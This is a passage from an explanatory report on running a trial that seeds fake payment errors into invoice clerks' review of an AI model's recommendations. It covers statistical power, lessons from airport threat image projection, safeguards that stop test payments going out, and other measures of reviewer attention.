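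The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption that a small pilot should check. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.2, and at 0.2 the trial would need 70 people per group. Randomising teams also increases the number needed, even if the correlation stays at 0.05. If results from different clerks in the same team of five have a correlation of 0.01, the design effect rises to 2.75 and each group needs eight teams, or 40 people.

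Even a full-size trial that finds the expected rise of 10 points will have a wide 95% interval, from about 3 to 17 points. Measuring the effect separately in the first and last months requires the full number of seeded errors in each period. Detecting a rise in wrongful rejections from 2% to 5% also requires about 590 good recommendations per group, before any correction for clustering.

Without a correction for repeated runs on the same material, noise can look like a real effect. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared versions of an AI code reviewer on eight pieces of code with planted defects, running each version three times on each piece. One version found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. Treating the 24 runs as independent tests gave a p-value of 0.017 for the difference. But the runs on one piece of code often all succeeded or all failed, and when Kwon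 treated the eight pieces as the units, the p-value rose to 0.0625, above the usual limit of 0.05.

If the invoice company has only six clerks, no number of seeded errors will be enough for a trial of this kind. There are only 20 ways to give the notice to three of the six. Even if all three clerks with the notice did better than all three without it, a split that clean, in either direction, would happen by chance 10% of the time. The company could instead have each clerk work for some months with the notice and some without, in random order. If all six caught more errors with it, a result that consistent, in either direction, would happen by chance about 3% of the time. But clerks who have seen the notice will remember it after it disappears, so this design may understate the effect. Pooling results with other companies that use the same assistant would be better.

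### Fake threats at airports

Airports have inserted fake threats into real baggage screening for decades. Threat image projection, described by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. When a security officer presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the officer inspects the bag again without the added image. EU rules require extra training for officers who catch too few of the fake threats.

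Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. They also had results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who were one standard deviation above average at catching fake threats had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the real item in a covert test. This is good evidence that seeded errors can measure a real skill.

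The method has several known weaknesses:

- Some fakes are easy to recognise. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 officers rate 600 images, and the ratings marked 34% as showing a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers might learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons.
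- Fakes were easier to catch than the items in covert tests, so the hit rate overstates how many real threats officers would find.
- Scores bunch together near the top. As the average rose, perhaps partly because officers had seen the same images before, it took more fakes to tell good officers from weaker ones.
- The airport could not calculate a false alarm rate, because officers also stop bags for liquids and laptops. Its data therefore cannot separate sensitivity from threshold.

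The number of fakes per person matters most when a score has consequences. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fakes per officer gave a reliability of 0.7 as long as the average hit rate stayed below 90%, and they recommend at least 0.8 before a score leads to retraining. With 20 seeded errors per clerk, reliability would be about 0.3 based on the airport's figures, or about 0.5 based on the correlation of 0.05 assumed above. Such scores can be good enough to compare two groups, but they are a poor basis for judging one clerk.

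A failure at Atlanta's airport in April 2006 shows what can happen when staff aren't told that an alert is a test. An officer saw a suspicious device on the screen, and the software did not display the usual message that the image was a test (Schneier, 2006, *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*). Staff searched the bags and found nothing. Checkpoints closed for about two hours, and the Los Angeles Times' *A 'Suspicious Image' Disrupts Atlanta Airport* reported at least 120 affected flights.

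### Inserting errors into real work

For payments, the opposite failure is more dangerous, because the company sends out real money if a clerk approves a seeded error and the system processes it as a real payment. The company should have two independent safeguards, such as a payment gateway that blocks anything on a secret list of seeded errors, and test account numbers that the bank will reject. If the clerk presses "Hold for a phone call", the screen should immediately show that the payment is a test, before anyone bothers the supplier. The audit record should carry a label that the clerk can't see before deciding, so that an investigator doesn't mistake the test for attempted fraud.

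Seeded errors should vary in difficulty and stay rare. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) offers a useful template, although its reviewers were AI systems. It made one clean copy of each scientific paper and three with planted errors, using subtle, clear and blatant versions of each type of error and putting only four errors in each flawed copy. A test with invoices might include an account in another country, an account in the right country that was opened two days ago, and an account that differs from the previous one by two digits. Each error needs evidence that a careful clerk could find. The clean cases should include genuine changes of account that someone has already confirmed by phone, because a nervous clerk is most likely to reject those payments.

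Twenty seeded errors per clerk over six months is less than one a week. Clerks will still meet more errors than usual, and people spot common targets more easily than rare ones, so the trial will probably overstate how many real frauds clerks catch. The comparison between groups remains fair if both get the same seeded errors and the same feedback. Telling clerks immediately about each error they missed is good training, but it could improve the comparison group so much that the notice appears to add nothing. The company can save that feedback for the end of the trial.

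The company should tell staff about the trial before it starts. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) apologised to the Linux kernel community, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, for the concern and extra work caused by an "inappropriately designed" project that had tested whether reviewers would notice deliberately flawed code. A company can tell staff and their representatives that it will insert test cases without telling them when. Clerks in both groups will then know that someone is watching, so the trial measures the effect of adding the notice to that knowledge. To estimate the effect of the announcement, the company can compare the share of changed accounts with a recorded phone call before the announcement with the share after it.

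Regulators and researchers have both suggested using seeded errors to test people who review AI output. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK data protection regulator's audit toolkit, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option for checking that human review is meaningful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output and responding to missed ones with a break, a change of task or retraining. A break does little harm, but retraining someone after one miss would make little sense where the average clerk misses 80% of seeded errors.

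### Other things to measure

People may notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, but they often left their own ratings unchanged after seeing a wrong AI rating. The test should therefore mainly measure whether the clerk stopped the payment, and it should not count a comment expressing doubt as a caught error.

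Several other measures help explain a result:

| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Compare the time spent on routine payments and on those with a warning sign | A clerk may leave the screen open without reading it |
| Evidence opened | Count how often clerks open the supplier file when an account has changed | Clerks may click out of habit |
| Quality of reasons | Have two readers, who don't know the clerk's group, mark whether each reason names a fact that someone could check | Clerks may copy a reason that worked before |
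| Off-record AI use | Run an anonymous survey, and watch for a sudden drop in use of the official assistant | People may hide it, or may have stopped using AI |

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching whether review time falls while approval rates stay the same, which may mean that reviewers are paying less attention. They warn that collecting such data is a form of workplace surveillance and that people game a measure once it becomes a target. The limits on access and appraisal described earlier should therefore apply to the trial too.

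An organisation can also use the seeded errors to test whether an outsider could reconstruct a case from the record alone. An auditor from another department could take ten sampled cases and write down what the assistant proposed, what the clerk saw, which checks ran, what the clerk did and who could still have stopped the payment. If the auditor cannot tell whether the screen showed the old account number, the record has a gap, even if the notice has doubled the number of errors that clerks catch.
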